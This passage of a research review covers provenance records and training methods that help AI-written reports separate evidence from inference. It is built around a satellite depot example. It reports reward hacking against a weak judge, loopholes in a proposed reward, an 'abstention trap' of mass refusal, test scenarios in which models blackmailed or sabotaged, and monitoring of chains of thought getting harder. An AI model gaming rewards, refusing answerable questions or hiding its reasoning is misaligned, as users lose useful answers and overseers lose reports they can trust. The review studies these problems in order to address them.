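The arithmetic of the first result is sound given its assumptions, but the result has limited reach because a real model's parameters depend on the world that produced its training data. A model from a world with a famous Dr Yamamoto would differ from one from a world without him. The second result leaves out what a model might learn elsewhere. The proof does not rule out that training on thousands of claims the supervisor can check might teach the model to decline in cases the supervisor can't check, though this is not guaranteed.

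Mason and Anand's experiments also show that a model's text is of some use in choosing which answers to check. They asked four small models 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and had a supervisor verify some of the answers. With no checking, 75.8 per cent of the replies were acceptable. Checking the 30 per cent of answers whose length looked most suspicious raised this to 87.6 per cent. Selecting answers by the model's internal uncertainty about each token raised it to 90.2 per cent. For citations, this internal measure was misleading because the models produced invented references more confidently than real ones, and looking up the reference worked better.

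Giving the supervisor the source record removes the first assumption, and often the third. Mason and Anand themselves place systems that pass on retrieval logs or secure records of origin outside their result. How much the record helps depends on the sentence:

| Sentence in the depot report | What a supervisor with the source record can establish |
|---|---|
| "The tool counted 14 trucks on 3 May." | Whether the tool returned that number |
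| "We checked the dates of both photographs." | Whether the log contains such a check |
| "The trucks are bringing goods in." | That nothing in the record supports it, so it needs a label as an assumption. Whether it is true remains open. |
| "We conclude this because the count rose." | That the count rose. Whether this produced the conclusion remains open. |

So a supervisor can still catch an invented observation or an unlabelled assumption, despite the impossibility argument. The argument does apply to the last sentence if the supervisor only reads, because the report and the record would look the same if the director's opinion had decided the matter. A supervisor who can also rerun the model can remove the remark about the director, or change the second count from 14 to 4, and see whether the conclusion changes.

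The record also has to be complete and short enough to search. If it runs to thousands of pages, checking one sentence may again take more time than the supervisor has, and an invented observation could go unnoticed even though a search of the record would expose it.

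## Records that tie each statement to its origin

A long source record is easier to search if each statement in the report points to the entries it depends on. The citations that Directive 206 requires provide some of these links, but a model can easily drop them when it summarises a report or saves a note from it. Some researchers therefore keep each claim's origin in a separate record that software maintains, so that rewording the claim cannot change it.

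### A graph of claims and sources

*Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) specifies such a record for agents that keep notes between sessions. He and Yu designed it for statements about the agent, its user and the people around them, but the same structure can hold the depot report.

The record is a graph, a set of items (*nodes*) joined by arrows. He and Yu write version h of it as

G_h = (V_h, E_h, λ)

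- V_h is the set of nodes. Each node is a piece of evidence or a claim.
- E_h is the set of arrows. An arrow from u to v means that v depends on u.
- λ gives each node four labels: its role, its statement, the period for which it is valid, and who may see it and for what purpose.

The arrows never form a loop, so a claim cannot support itself. A node that no arrow leads to is a *root*, where the trail ends. The roles fall into three groups:

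| Group | Roles |
|---|---|
| Grounded | Observed event, attributed report |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation (such as a subtraction), interpretation, recorded belief |
| Unverified | Model prior (something recalled from training), unverified retrieval, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis |

To give a claim a new role, the software adds a new node and lists everything that node depends on. The old node stays as it was. The new node cannot have a grounded role if anything on its list is unverified. With D for the list, U for the unverified roles and X for the grounded ones, the rule for a new node v is:

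If role(u) ∈ U for any u in D, then role(v) ∉ X.

So a guess can become a labelled hypothesis but not an observation. The depot report gives this graph:

```
A ────┐
      ├──> I ────┐
M ────┘          │
                 │
R ───────────────┼──> C
                 │
P1 ─────> H1 ────┤
                 │
P2 ─────> H2 ────┘
```

| Node | Statement | Role |
|---|---|---|
| A | The tool returned 4 for 10 April | Observed event |
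| M | The tool returned 14 for 3 May | Observed event |
| I | The second count was ten higher | Deterministic derivation |
| R | A newspaper quotes an official as saying that an exercise starts in June | Attributed report |
| P1 | Depots usually supply units nearby | Model prior |
| P2 | Trucks at a depot before an exercise are usually delivering | Model prior |
| H1 | The depot supplies the units taking part | Hypothesis |
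| H2 | The trucks are bringing goods in | Hypothesis |
| C | The army is probably stockpiling for the exercise | Probabilistic interpretation |

R counts as an attributed report only if the software has checked that the article came from the newspaper. Otherwise, R is an unverified retrieval.

### Deciding what the report may assert

Before a report goes out, software splits it into statements and looks each one up in the graph. It labels each statement "supported", "unknown" (nothing in the record qualifies as support) or "unavailable" (someone has deleted or locked a necessary source for the statement). It also flags conflicting sources and outdated claims.

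He and Yu's release rule lets a statement α through only if the supporting nodes include a claim x for which

statement(α) = statement(x) and status(α) = supported.

The statement must also include any qualification the organisation's policy requires, and the reader must have permission to see it. If the record has changed since the model drafted the report, the software must check the statement again or, if policy allows, date it with a phrase like "as of the last session".

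"An exercise starts in June" fails this test because R contains only what an official reportedly said. "The army is stockpiling" fails because it drops the "probably" in C. Whether C itself may be released depends on the policy, which could require H1 and H2 to appear next to it. The software can also release a message about the record, such as "We have no evidence on which units the depot supplies", without implying that the depot supplies none.

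### Withdrawing a source

Suppose the newspaper retracts its article. The software marks R as withdrawn and works out again which claims still have support. A claim may have several alternative sets of dependencies, each sufficient to support it. It keeps its support if at least one set survives whole:

v has valid support if some set D for v meets the policy and no item in D has been withdrawn.

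C has only one such set, and R is in it, so C loses its support. A, M and I are unaffected. The report can still state that the second count was ten higher, but not that the army is probably stockpiling for a June exercise.

If the army had also published a calendar with the June date, C would have a second supporting set, with the calendar in place of R, so it would still be supported without R. Another newspaper's reprint of the article would not help, because the reprint also derives from R. Withdrawing M instead, perhaps because the photograph was of another depot, would remove support from I and C but would not affect the official's statement.

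The change affects only future releases, so an analyst still has to find and correct the reports that have already gone out.

The links are more useful if they lead to the original material. *Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that records a change only when it has at least two different values, and links each value to a dated fact and its source image. For the depot, it would store "4, then 14" with both photographs, so a reader could recount the trucks.

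### Shared memory and incident reports

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tracks the origins of notes in a memory that several agents share. When an agent writes a note, the system links it to the memories the agent had retrieved and the sources it could see. The system ranks notes by relevance multiplied by a trust score, which is the product of factors for the sources, the rewriting and the writer.

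Suppose a note summarises a source with a trust of 0.8. The factor for one summary is 0.87 and the usual factor for the writer is 0.95, so the note's trust is 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.95, or about 0.66. An answer needs a trust of 0.30, a low- or medium-risk action 0.60, and a high-risk action 0.85. The note could therefore support anything except a high-risk action. If the source has an "untrusted" label, a further factor of 0.25 reduces the note's trust to 0.17, which is too low even for an answer.

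*DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) applies a similar idea to reports on computer intrusions. Other software monitors a network, estimates how far an attack has progressed, chooses a response and picks out the events that mattered most. DeepFaith turns this output into text fields, from which a language model writes the report. A checker then calculates the share of the report's claims that match the evidence. If the share is below 0.8, the model rewrites the report.

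The tests of these systems differ too much for their scores to be compared:

| | He and Yu | MAP-Graph | DeepFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 24 hand-written cases | 2,700 synthetic office, software and research tasks, one run | Emulated attacks on a test network, ten runs |
| Language model | None | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
| Measure | Unsafe claims released without qualification | Tasks with an acceptable decision | Claims that match the evidence |
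| Result | 0 of 19 | 94.96% | 0.92 |
| Baselines | 19 of 19 with no checks, 18 of 19 with source tags | 65.52–74.67% for seven other memory systems | 0.68 for the plain model, 0.72 for a template, 0.75 with chain-of-thought prompting |
| Reported cost | None for a working agent | About 4,815 tokens, 40 nodes and 247 links per task | Report length only (130 tokens) |

The rule from He and Yu also passed all five claims it should have passed. But they wrote the cases, the correct answers and the software themselves. Their result confirms that the software follows its specification, but it doesn't show how well a language model would fill in the graph.

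MAP-Graph's strongest competitor on this measure put the same kinds of label on each note but did not trace the note's ancestors. The competitor used slightly more tokens, so tracing did not require more text, though nobody measured the extra time. The 94.96 per cent figure counts any safe refusal as a success when the system should not have acted. MAP-Graph chose exactly the right response in 72.70 per cent of tasks. Much of its safety came from the final check on actions, without which unsafe actions rose from 1.5 to 27.0 per cent. Removing the trust scores instead raised them to 8.6 per cent. The benchmark supplied the trust labels, which real sources seldom have.

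DeepFaith's score benefits from using the same measure to choose which reports to rewrite and to grade them. The advantage is probably modest, since DeepFaith still scored 0.86 without the final check. Surprisingly, the template, which fills fixed sentences directly from the evidence, had 28 per cent of its claims marked as unsupported, so the matching may penalise some correct wording. A report can also pass with errors. In Phan and colleagues' example, a report scored 0.83 and went to the analyst, although about one claim in six had no match.

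The larger problem for an analyst is that DeepFaith's "evidence" includes other models' inferences. In the same example, one model gave a 78 per cent probability that the attacker was moving between machines, so a sentence naming that stage of the attack would count as supported. DeepFaith prompts for more cautious wording when the probability is low, but a depot system built this way could still score "the army is stockpiling" as faithful because another model had estimated it. He and Yu's graph would label the estimate as a probabilistic interpretation.

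### Whether models count one source twice

A record of origins helps only if the model writing the report uses it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tested this with 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagreed, for example about which cabinet held a binder. It compared a single report, the same report repeated, a second speaker relaying the same original record, and a second speaker with a separate record. Each prompt stated where the reports came from. The study measured how many percentage points the share of answers favouring one option moved.

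Most of the models the researchers could score gave far more weight to a separate record than to a relayed copy. On 300 closely matched scenarios, repeating and relaying one record moved GPT-5.4's answers by 4 points in total, and making the second record separate moved them by a further 75. Claude Opus 4.7 was an exception, because the relayed copy and the separate record each moved its answers by about 27 points. GPT-6 Sol's answers moved 24 points the other way when one record was repeated and relayed, and the researchers do not explain why.

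They then gave three Qwen models a *ledger* that listed each source's record, past accuracy, evidence quality and timing. The ledger added no new facts to the scenario. In another version, they added a rule for weighing evidence, which included an instruction not to treat repeated reports from one source as independent confirmation. The table gives the shifts over all 500 scenarios. The same-source figures are sums of the published effects of repetition and of a second speaker.

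| Model | Added report | Original text | Ledger | Ledger and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Same source | 5.0 | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| | Separate source | 35.0 | 36.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Same source | 7.8 | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| | Separate source | 59.4 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Same source | 18.8 | 7.4 | 15.8 |
| | Separate source | 28.6 | 25.4 | 44.8 |

A relay adds no new observation, so the same-source figure should be close to zero. The ledger alone moved it closer to zero in all three models but hardly changed the weight of a separate source. Adding the rule increased that weight by about 19 to 22 points. But irrelevant filler of the same length also raised it in the two larger models, to 65.6 and 42.6 points. For Qwen3.6-27B, that is almost as high as with the ledger and rule together.

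Copies are common in real sources. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) used software to link 18.9 per cent of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. It also tested four models on false claims about invented people, so the models could not check the claims against what they knew. The model phi4 accepted 21 per cent of the false claims when given one report and 90 per cent when given three identical reprints instead. Adding a table showing that all three came from one wire story lowered phi4's acceptance rate only to 88 per cent, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76 to 1 per cent.

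Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64 per cent of the false claims after a single report but fewer after three acknowledged copies, so it gave the copies less weight than one article. A note that the reports were reprints had a similar effect, but the model then accepted almost none of the true claims either. Another approach is to remove the copies before the model sees them. In a test with claims inserted into real news articles, this cut phi4's acceptance of copied false claims from around 60 per cent to 9 per cent, while its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

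Counting each source once can also discard useful evidence. Suppose a source gives three reports, each 65 per cent likely to be right, and the two possible answers start out equally likely. If the reports are copies, three that agree still make the answer 65 per cent likely. If their errors are independent, the odds are (0.65/0.35)³, or about 6.4 to 1, which is 86 per cent. For measurements with normally distributed errors, k reports whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

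k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Three reports are therefore worth 3 when ρ is 0, 1.5 when it is 0.5 and 1 when it is 1.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested an instruction to count each source once. When reports from one source had independent errors, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction exactly in all 744 cases, and their estimates were further from the correct probability than without it. Three photographs of the depot from one satellite, for example, can each add evidence, unlike three copies of one photograph. A good record should therefore show how reports depend on each other as well as whether they share a source.

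### Where records fail

A record can correctly link a statement to a source that is wrong. If the official lied about June, every arrow in the depot graph would still be correct. As He and Yu acknowledge, a claim can be false even when it is supported, or true without support.

Two sources may also look independent because the record is incomplete. He and Yu call two claims independent if they have no root in common, which works only if the graph includes any origin they share. If two newspapers rewrote the same press release without mentioning it, the graph would show two roots. Software may not find the connection either. The text-matching program that Metales and colleagues used caught 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had reworded. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) does not count two chains as confirmation if both pass through the same family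 of models, even if they share no document, because such models may make the same mistakes.

A model can also assign the wrong role when it writes an entry. Suppose it enters "The trucks are bringing goods in" as an observed event and lists only the two counts as dependencies. The rule against promoting guesses will not catch this, because the guess is missing from the list. Software can prevent some of these errors by creating the entries for tool results itself. The software should not rely on labels within the text, because *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed origin changes how much weight models give to evidence even when nothing authenticates that origin.

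Automatic links have the opposite weakness. MAP-Graph links a note to everything the agent retrieved or could see, whether or not it supports the note. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of provenance in agents that a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. In the depot graph, an arrow from the director's opinion to C would help explain the conclusion, but the release rule must not count it as support.

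The release rule also depends on software finding every claim in the prose. "The stockpiling began in May" presupposes that the army is stockpiling, and a program that checks only the date would miss that claim. He and Yu acknowledge that such presuppositions can get past their check, and their test software does not extract claims from ordinary text.

Facts recalled from training have no source to link to. The graph can record which model produced P1, but not which documents the model learned it from. He and Yu therefore admit recalled material only as a marked hypothesis. They exempt general knowledge from the release rule, which is reasonable for an assistant that mostly has to avoid inventing things about its user. But a depot report is almost entirely about the outside world, so the same exemption would let H1 through unchecked. An analyst would need a narrower exemption that didn't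 cover any recalled fact the conclusion depends on.

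## Training models to mark what they inferred

Software can preserve a label, but a model usually has to assign it first. If the model records a guess about the trucks as an observed event, every report that uses the entry repeats the mistake. Developers can teach the difference between evidence and inference directly by showing models example reports with labelled sentences. They can also reward models for citing sources that support their claims, admitting when they don't know something, or giving an honest account of their work after the answer, but these rewards don't teach the difference directly.

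### Examples with labelled sentences

Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples. Here, each example contains a request, some documents and a finished answer, and training makes the model more likely to write that answer. *GenProve* (2026) uses answers in which each sentence has tags. Each tag identifies a document and a sentence in it, and labels the answer sentence's relation to that source as quotation, compression or inference.

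After fine-tuning, *GenProve* applies *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to each question, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score has two parts, which compare the answer's content and its tags with those of a reference answer. The tag part is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's tags that are right) with recall (the share of the reference tags it found). If the reference has six tags and the model gives four, three of them right, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6.

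This design nearly suits the depot report, but every tag points to a source sentence, so none fits an assumption such as "The trucks are bringing goods in". The examples may also be tagged inconsistently, since the graduate students who used similar categories for *TROVE* agreed only moderately on which one applied.

Labelling evidence by hand is expensive, but some training works without it. *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026) trained a model only to judge whether a document supported, contradicted or did not mention a claim. When the prompt also asked for quotations, their overlap with passages chosen by human annotators rose from 0.493 before training to 0.564 after it. The paper attributes this gain to better verdicts. A model that answers "not mentioned" quotes nothing, so correcting the verdict also corrects the evidence. The result doesn't show that a model would learn to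 label its assumptions in the same way.

Models can also learn the content of a training text without learning that the label applies to it. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, fine-tuned models on documents that began and ended with a notice that they were fictional. The models later identified the claims as fictional only about 9 per cent of the time. Penman raised this to about 91 per cent by dropping the notices and using a separate module to edit the changes that training made to the model. A model trained on many reports that "assume the trucks are bringing goods in" might learn as a fact that trucks at depots bring goods in. Trainers could reduce this risk by varying which way the goods move.

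### Rewards for supported citations

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), an early system trained to cite sources, collected references as it browsed the web, which helped human graders compare its answers. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) learned from human ratings to back its answers with verbatim quotations. Self-RAG (2023) learned to write markers indicating whether a retrieved passage supported its text. Newer systems often use a judge model to check whether the sources support the answer, and the result serves as a reward in training.

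*DR Tulu* (2025) rewards a deep research model partly for its citations. It checks that each citation points to a real search result. A judge then gives each cited claim 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none, and separately scores whether the cited text is relevant. A claim without a citation scores 0 if the judge decides it needs one and 1 otherwise.

This rule could discourage a model from labelling its assumptions. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a similar rule. Its prompt requires citations for concrete factual claims, numbers and comparisons, but not for introductions, transitions or summaries of cited claims. The prompt does not mention assumptions or inferences, so a judge could give 0 to "We assume that the trucks are bringing goods in". If the model cited the truck counts after that sentence, it might get 0.5 for partial support and full marks for relevance, although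 the counts do not show which way the goods are moving.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, reward citations that form a chain leading to the answer. Their training questions describe something through a series of clues, and a model turns each clue into a checklist item. An item counts if the response names everything the clue refers to, the cited pages support it, and other supported items connect it to the final answer. With A = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

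R = (1 − α)A + αAr

where r is the share of items satisfied, divided by the best share among the attempts at that question. The researchers set α to 0.3. If two attempts are both correct but satisfy eight and four of ten items, they earn 1.0 and 0.85. A wrong answer earns nothing.

They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 2,234 questions and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. The support figures in the table come from questions that all three versions could answer, which averaged 10.1 checklist items each.

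| Training | Correct answers | Items supported by cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 20.5% | 6.2 |
| Plus reward for correct answers | 18.9% | 5.3 |
| Plus reward for correct answers and connected citations | 24.8% | 6.6 |

When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, it learned to guess from the last few clues without checking the others, so its answers were less well supported. The citation reward reversed this but needed safeguards. Without the connection check, a smaller model learned to satisfy single clues with things unrelated to its answer, and its accuracy fell from 17.5 to 15.1 per cent. The researchers also count at most 20 web addresses per response, so that a model cannot gain by citing everything it finds.

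Giving the citation bonus only for correct answers also helped, and accuracy fell to 13.3 per cent without that condition. But the condition suits puzzles with a known answer better than intelligence work, because a depot report that labels all its evidence properly and reaches a reasonable but wrong conclusion would receive the same reward as a fabrication.

### Rewards for admitting ignorance

A model that gets 1 point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise should always guess, because "I don't know" never scores. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is higher than the reward for admitting uncertainty only when p is above 0.5.

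*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) makes the reward for "I don't know" adjustable. If that reward is a, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability that the model is right, is above (1 + a)/2. Setting a to 0.5 would favour answering only when the model is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

The training method matters too. Wei and colleagues score each reply relative to the others in its group:

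advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If both get a reward of −1, both advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from them. If "I don't know" gets 0 instead, their advantages become −1 and +1, and the model becomes more likely to admit uncertainty.

The next table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of factual questions when it was given retrieved documents. "Right-or-wrong reward" gives −1 for both wrong answers and "I don't know".

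| Training | Correct | Admitted uncertainty | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-way reward halved the wrong answers but lowered accuracy by about four points. It can also make a model decline far too many questions. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, which then declined 83.0 per cent of questions from one collection and answered only 11.9 per cent correctly, down from 23.0 per cent before training.

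They call this the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of replies contain wrong answers and refusals but no correct answer, so the refusals score highest. Once the model refuses everything, all replies get the same reward and learning stops. This does not always happen. Wei and colleagues trained the same starting model with the same rewards, and it still got 23.5 per cent right on that collection.

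Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by varying the reward for "I don't know" by question. It scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any reply in the group is correct, and +1 if none is. They also begin training with a stage that mostly encourages answering. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method cut wrong answers from 55.3 to 16.7 per cent and raised correct answers from 38.7 to 42.7 per cent.

This method can count a lucky guess as knowledge. A model with a 10 per cent chance of guessing right on each attempt will do so at least once in eight attempts 57 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸), and the method will then penalise an honest "I don't know". Short factual answers also leave out the most useful kind of reply for an analyst, which falls between a refusal and a flat answer, such as "We don't know which way the goods are moving, but if they are going in, the army is probably stockpiling."

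### An honest account after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second text, called a *confession*, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and reports any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce that reward.

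The OpenAI researchers compare this to an "anonymous tip line", in a passage Willison (2026) quotes. Someone who cheated on the task can report the cheating, collect a reward for the report and keep the original reward.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without counting reliably. Its first sentence had 11 words. The confession admitted that the counts were not right. For the depot, a confession might read:

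> The report states that the depot supplies the units taking part. That isn't in the source record, and I should have marked it as an assumption.

OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess is higher than that, unless it broke its instructions every time. If it broke them in half of all cases, for example, it failed to confess 8.8 per cent of its violations.

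OpenAI also used a weak judge that the model could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, which seemed to improve but got worse. Its confessions became more accurate, although the same weak judge scored them. According to OpenAI, this happened because a true account with evidence is usually easier to write than a coherent false one. The company calls the work a proof of concept and did not train with the method at large scale.

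Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as when the model failed to recognise its mistake. This limits the method for hidden premises, because a model cannot confess to assuming a direction for the trucks if it has not detected that assumption. The confession also leaves the main report unchanged, so a reader who sees only the report will still take the assumption for a fact.

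### What preference training rewards

Many developers also train models on people's preferences. Graders compare two answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will choose, and the language model learns to score well with it. A common formula for the prediction is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. Suppose graders choose the flat depot report over the labelled one 60 per cent of the time because it reads better. The reward model will then score the flat report about 0.41 higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. The language model will learn to write flat reports even though 40 per cent of the choices went the other way.

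The evidence that this happens is indirect. Wei and colleagues also tested models trained on preferences. Without documents, wrong answers averaged over four sets of questions rose after this training from 53.1 to 57.8 per cent for Llama and from 61.4 to 62.5 per cent for Qwen. With documents, they fell from 54.1 to 49.6 per cent for Llama and from 46.5 to 45.6 per cent for Qwen. Llama without documents also admitted uncertainty more often after preference training. The right-or-wrong reward had a much clearer effect, eliminating nearly all admissions of uncertainty.

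*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional tests. Fine-tuning on examples in which a judge model had found no misconduct reduced the rate of this misconduct from 22 to 15 per cent. Choosing examples by their scores from Anthropic's preference model worked even less well. The researchers think those scores poorly reflected how an assistant should behave in such situations. The result concerns ethics, not prose style, but it shows that a model of general preferences can be a poor guide to a particular kind of good conduct.

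Mason and Anand make the broader objection that training on text can teach a model to sound confident, format its citations and hedge appropriately while it fabricates. Graders who like hedges could therefore cause a problem too, because they might get reports full of "we assume" and "probably", placed wherever these phrases please the reader. To prevent this, trainers need to compare each label with the evidence.

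### A training set with a fixed source record

A trainer can make that comparison automatically by inventing the cases. The trainer decides what is true at each depot and which facts to put in the source record. The model gets only the record and cannot search for more. A program can therefore check whether any given fact was available to the model.

The trainer should write several versions of each case. One has the truck counts and the news article. Another adds a gate log showing that the trucks arrived full and left empty, and another has a log showing the reverse. The sentence "The trucks are bringing goods in" then needs different treatment:

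| Gate log in the record | Correct treatment |
|---|---|
| None | Mark it as an assumption |
| Trucks arrived full and left empty | Present it as an observation |
| Trucks arrived empty and left full | Do not assert it |

A model can't do well on all three by learning that sentences about trucks are usually assumptions. It has to consult the record.

The model can list its claims in a form alongside the report, giving each claim's content, label and record entry, so that a program can check them easily. If the form gives the direction as "in", labels it "observation" and cites a gate log that does not exist, the program deducts points without needing a judge model. A judge would still have to check that the report's wording matches the form, because a model could label the direction as an inference in the form but state it as fact in the report.

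### A simple reward and its loopholes

A first attempt at a reward might be

R = C + S − 2M

- C is +1 for a correct conclusion, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none.
- S is the share of claims presented as observations that the record supports, or 0 if there are none.
- M is the share of all claims that present something absent from the record as an observation.

Suppose the army is stockpiling in 60 per cent of the cases with the original depot record. A report that concludes it is stockpiling has an expected C of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. In the first depot draft, only one of the four flat claims is properly presented, so S is 0.25, M is 0.75 and the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.25 − 1.5 = −1.05. In the improved draft, both claims presented as observations are in the record and nothing is mislabelled, so S is 1, M is 0 and the expected reward is 0.2 + 1 − 0 = 1.2.

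One of the reward's two obvious loopholes is that the model can mark as inference anything it might get wrong. If it keeps the truck counts as observations but writes "we infer that an official mentioned an exercise", it still earns 1.2 and can't be penalized for misreporting the article. Marking every claim as an inference would reduce S to zero, so the model does best by keeping one safe observation and marking the rest as inferences.

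Or the model can say very little. A report consisting of one truck count earns 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, which beats the improved draft whenever the conclusion is less than 50 per cent likely to be right. Gao and colleagues' abstention trap suggests that models will learn to do this.

A better version is R = C + F − 2M′, where F is the share of the relevant record entries that the report correctly presents as observations, and M′ counts both inferences labelled as observations and observations labelled as inferences. The three relevant entries in the depot record are the two counts and the official's statement.

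| Report | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | −1.05 | −0.63 |
| Improved draft | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Improved draft with the official's statement marked as an inference | 1.20 | 0.47 |
| One truck count only | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The model could still exploit the revised reward by adding 15 trivial observations to the first draft, such as the file sizes of the photographs. M′ would fall from 3/4 to 3/19 and the reward would rise from −0.63 to 0.55, even though every original mistake remained. The trainer could prevent this by counting only claims that bear on the conclusion, much as Zhang and colleagues require each supported item to connect to the answer.

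The program also doesn't penalize unstated assumptions. The improved draft would lose no points for leaving out the assumption that the trucks are bringing goods in. But the trainer knows which fact is missing from the record, so the program can add points when the report states that fact as an assumption. It would also need to limit the number of assumptions, or the model could list everything it can think of.

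Finally, C treats "is stockpiling" and "is probably stockpiling" alike. The trainer could instead ask for a probability and deduct the squared error. If stockpiling occurs in 60 per cent of such cases, the average deduction is 0.24 for stating 60 per cent and 0.33 for stating 90 per cent.

This reward is a proposal, although researchers have tried some of its parts separately:

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
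| Labels that link each sentence to a source | Used in training by *GenProve* |
| Different rewards for right, wrong and no answer | Tested by Wei and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues |
| Credit only for evidence connected to the answer | Tested by Zhang and colleagues |
| Versions of a record that change a sentence's correct label | Proposal |
| Penalties for mislabelling in both directions | Proposal, though *GenProve*'s score for tags is similar |
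| Credit for stating the premise the trainer removed | Proposal |

### Whether the habit would carry over

A model trained on invented depots might label its claims well only in depot reports. Kutasov and colleagues found this kind of gap in their work on misconduct. Training on situations close to their tests lowered misconduct scores on those tests but did not reduce misconduct in a separate, broader audit. They warn that such training can hide a problem by making the test that would reveal it unreliable.

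Training worked better when the example responses also discussed the values behind the decision. Misconduct fell to about 3 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for examples that mainly showed the right action. The researchers then used conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. These were quite unlike the tests, where Claude itself faced the dilemma and could act. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations matched the result of about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests, and the model also did better in the audit.

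The quality of the advice mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misconduct rose from about 1 to 19 per cent.

The equivalent for evidence labels would be a conversation in which an analyst asks whether "satellite photographs show the army stockpiling" is acceptable, and the model explains that the photographs show only trucks and that stockpiling is an inference. Trainers could mix such conversations with labelled reports from medicine, finance and software. The misconduct results don't show that this would work, because a model may try to be honest and still not notice an assumption.

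Training on relevant documents before fine-tuning may also help. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. The models could end up with different values depending on which specification the texts discussed. Training on a text that explains why analysts separate evidence from judgment might similarly affect what a model learns from labelled reports.

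Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about alignment training in general, writing that it often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice conversations, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that their results depended heavily on the choice of examples. Their experiments mostly used older Claude models, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward. Opus 4.8 likewise reported its work honestly in most short tests but not always in long sessions.

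Newer models may also make honest self-reports harder to check. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's confessions still worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought, but those tests used GPT-5 Thinking. If a newer model assumes that the trucks are bringing goods in and never writes this down, a trainer has no written reasoning to compare with its confession. The trainer can then detect the omission only if they already know that the argument needs that premise.

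## Testing reports with cases whose evidence is known

A model trained on labelled reports may learn to satisfy the trainer's scoring program without learning to separate evidence from inference. To check for this, an overseer needs new cases whose correct labels they already know. They can create these cases by changing one thing in a complete source record or a sound report. The change determines what a good report, or a good review of one, should contain.

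### Three tests on the depot report

In one test, the overseer deletes the news article from the source record and has the model write the report again. The new report should keep the truck counts and either drop the June exercise or label it as an assumption. If it still contains "An official quoted in the press says an exercise starts in June", the model has presented as observed something that is no longer in the record. The model may remember the article from training, but a reader can't look up that memory. Before running the test, the overseer must check that nothing else in the record, including the user's request, mentions June.

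In one test, the overseer asks for a conclusion that depends on a fact missing from the record. The depot record already lacks such a fact, since it doesn't show which way the goods are moving. The report passes if it states the direction as an assumption or declines to draw a conclusion without it. It fails if it states the direction as fact, or concludes that the army is stockpiling without mentioning the direction. A second version with a gate log that shows the direction, as in the training cases, will catch a model that hedges everything.

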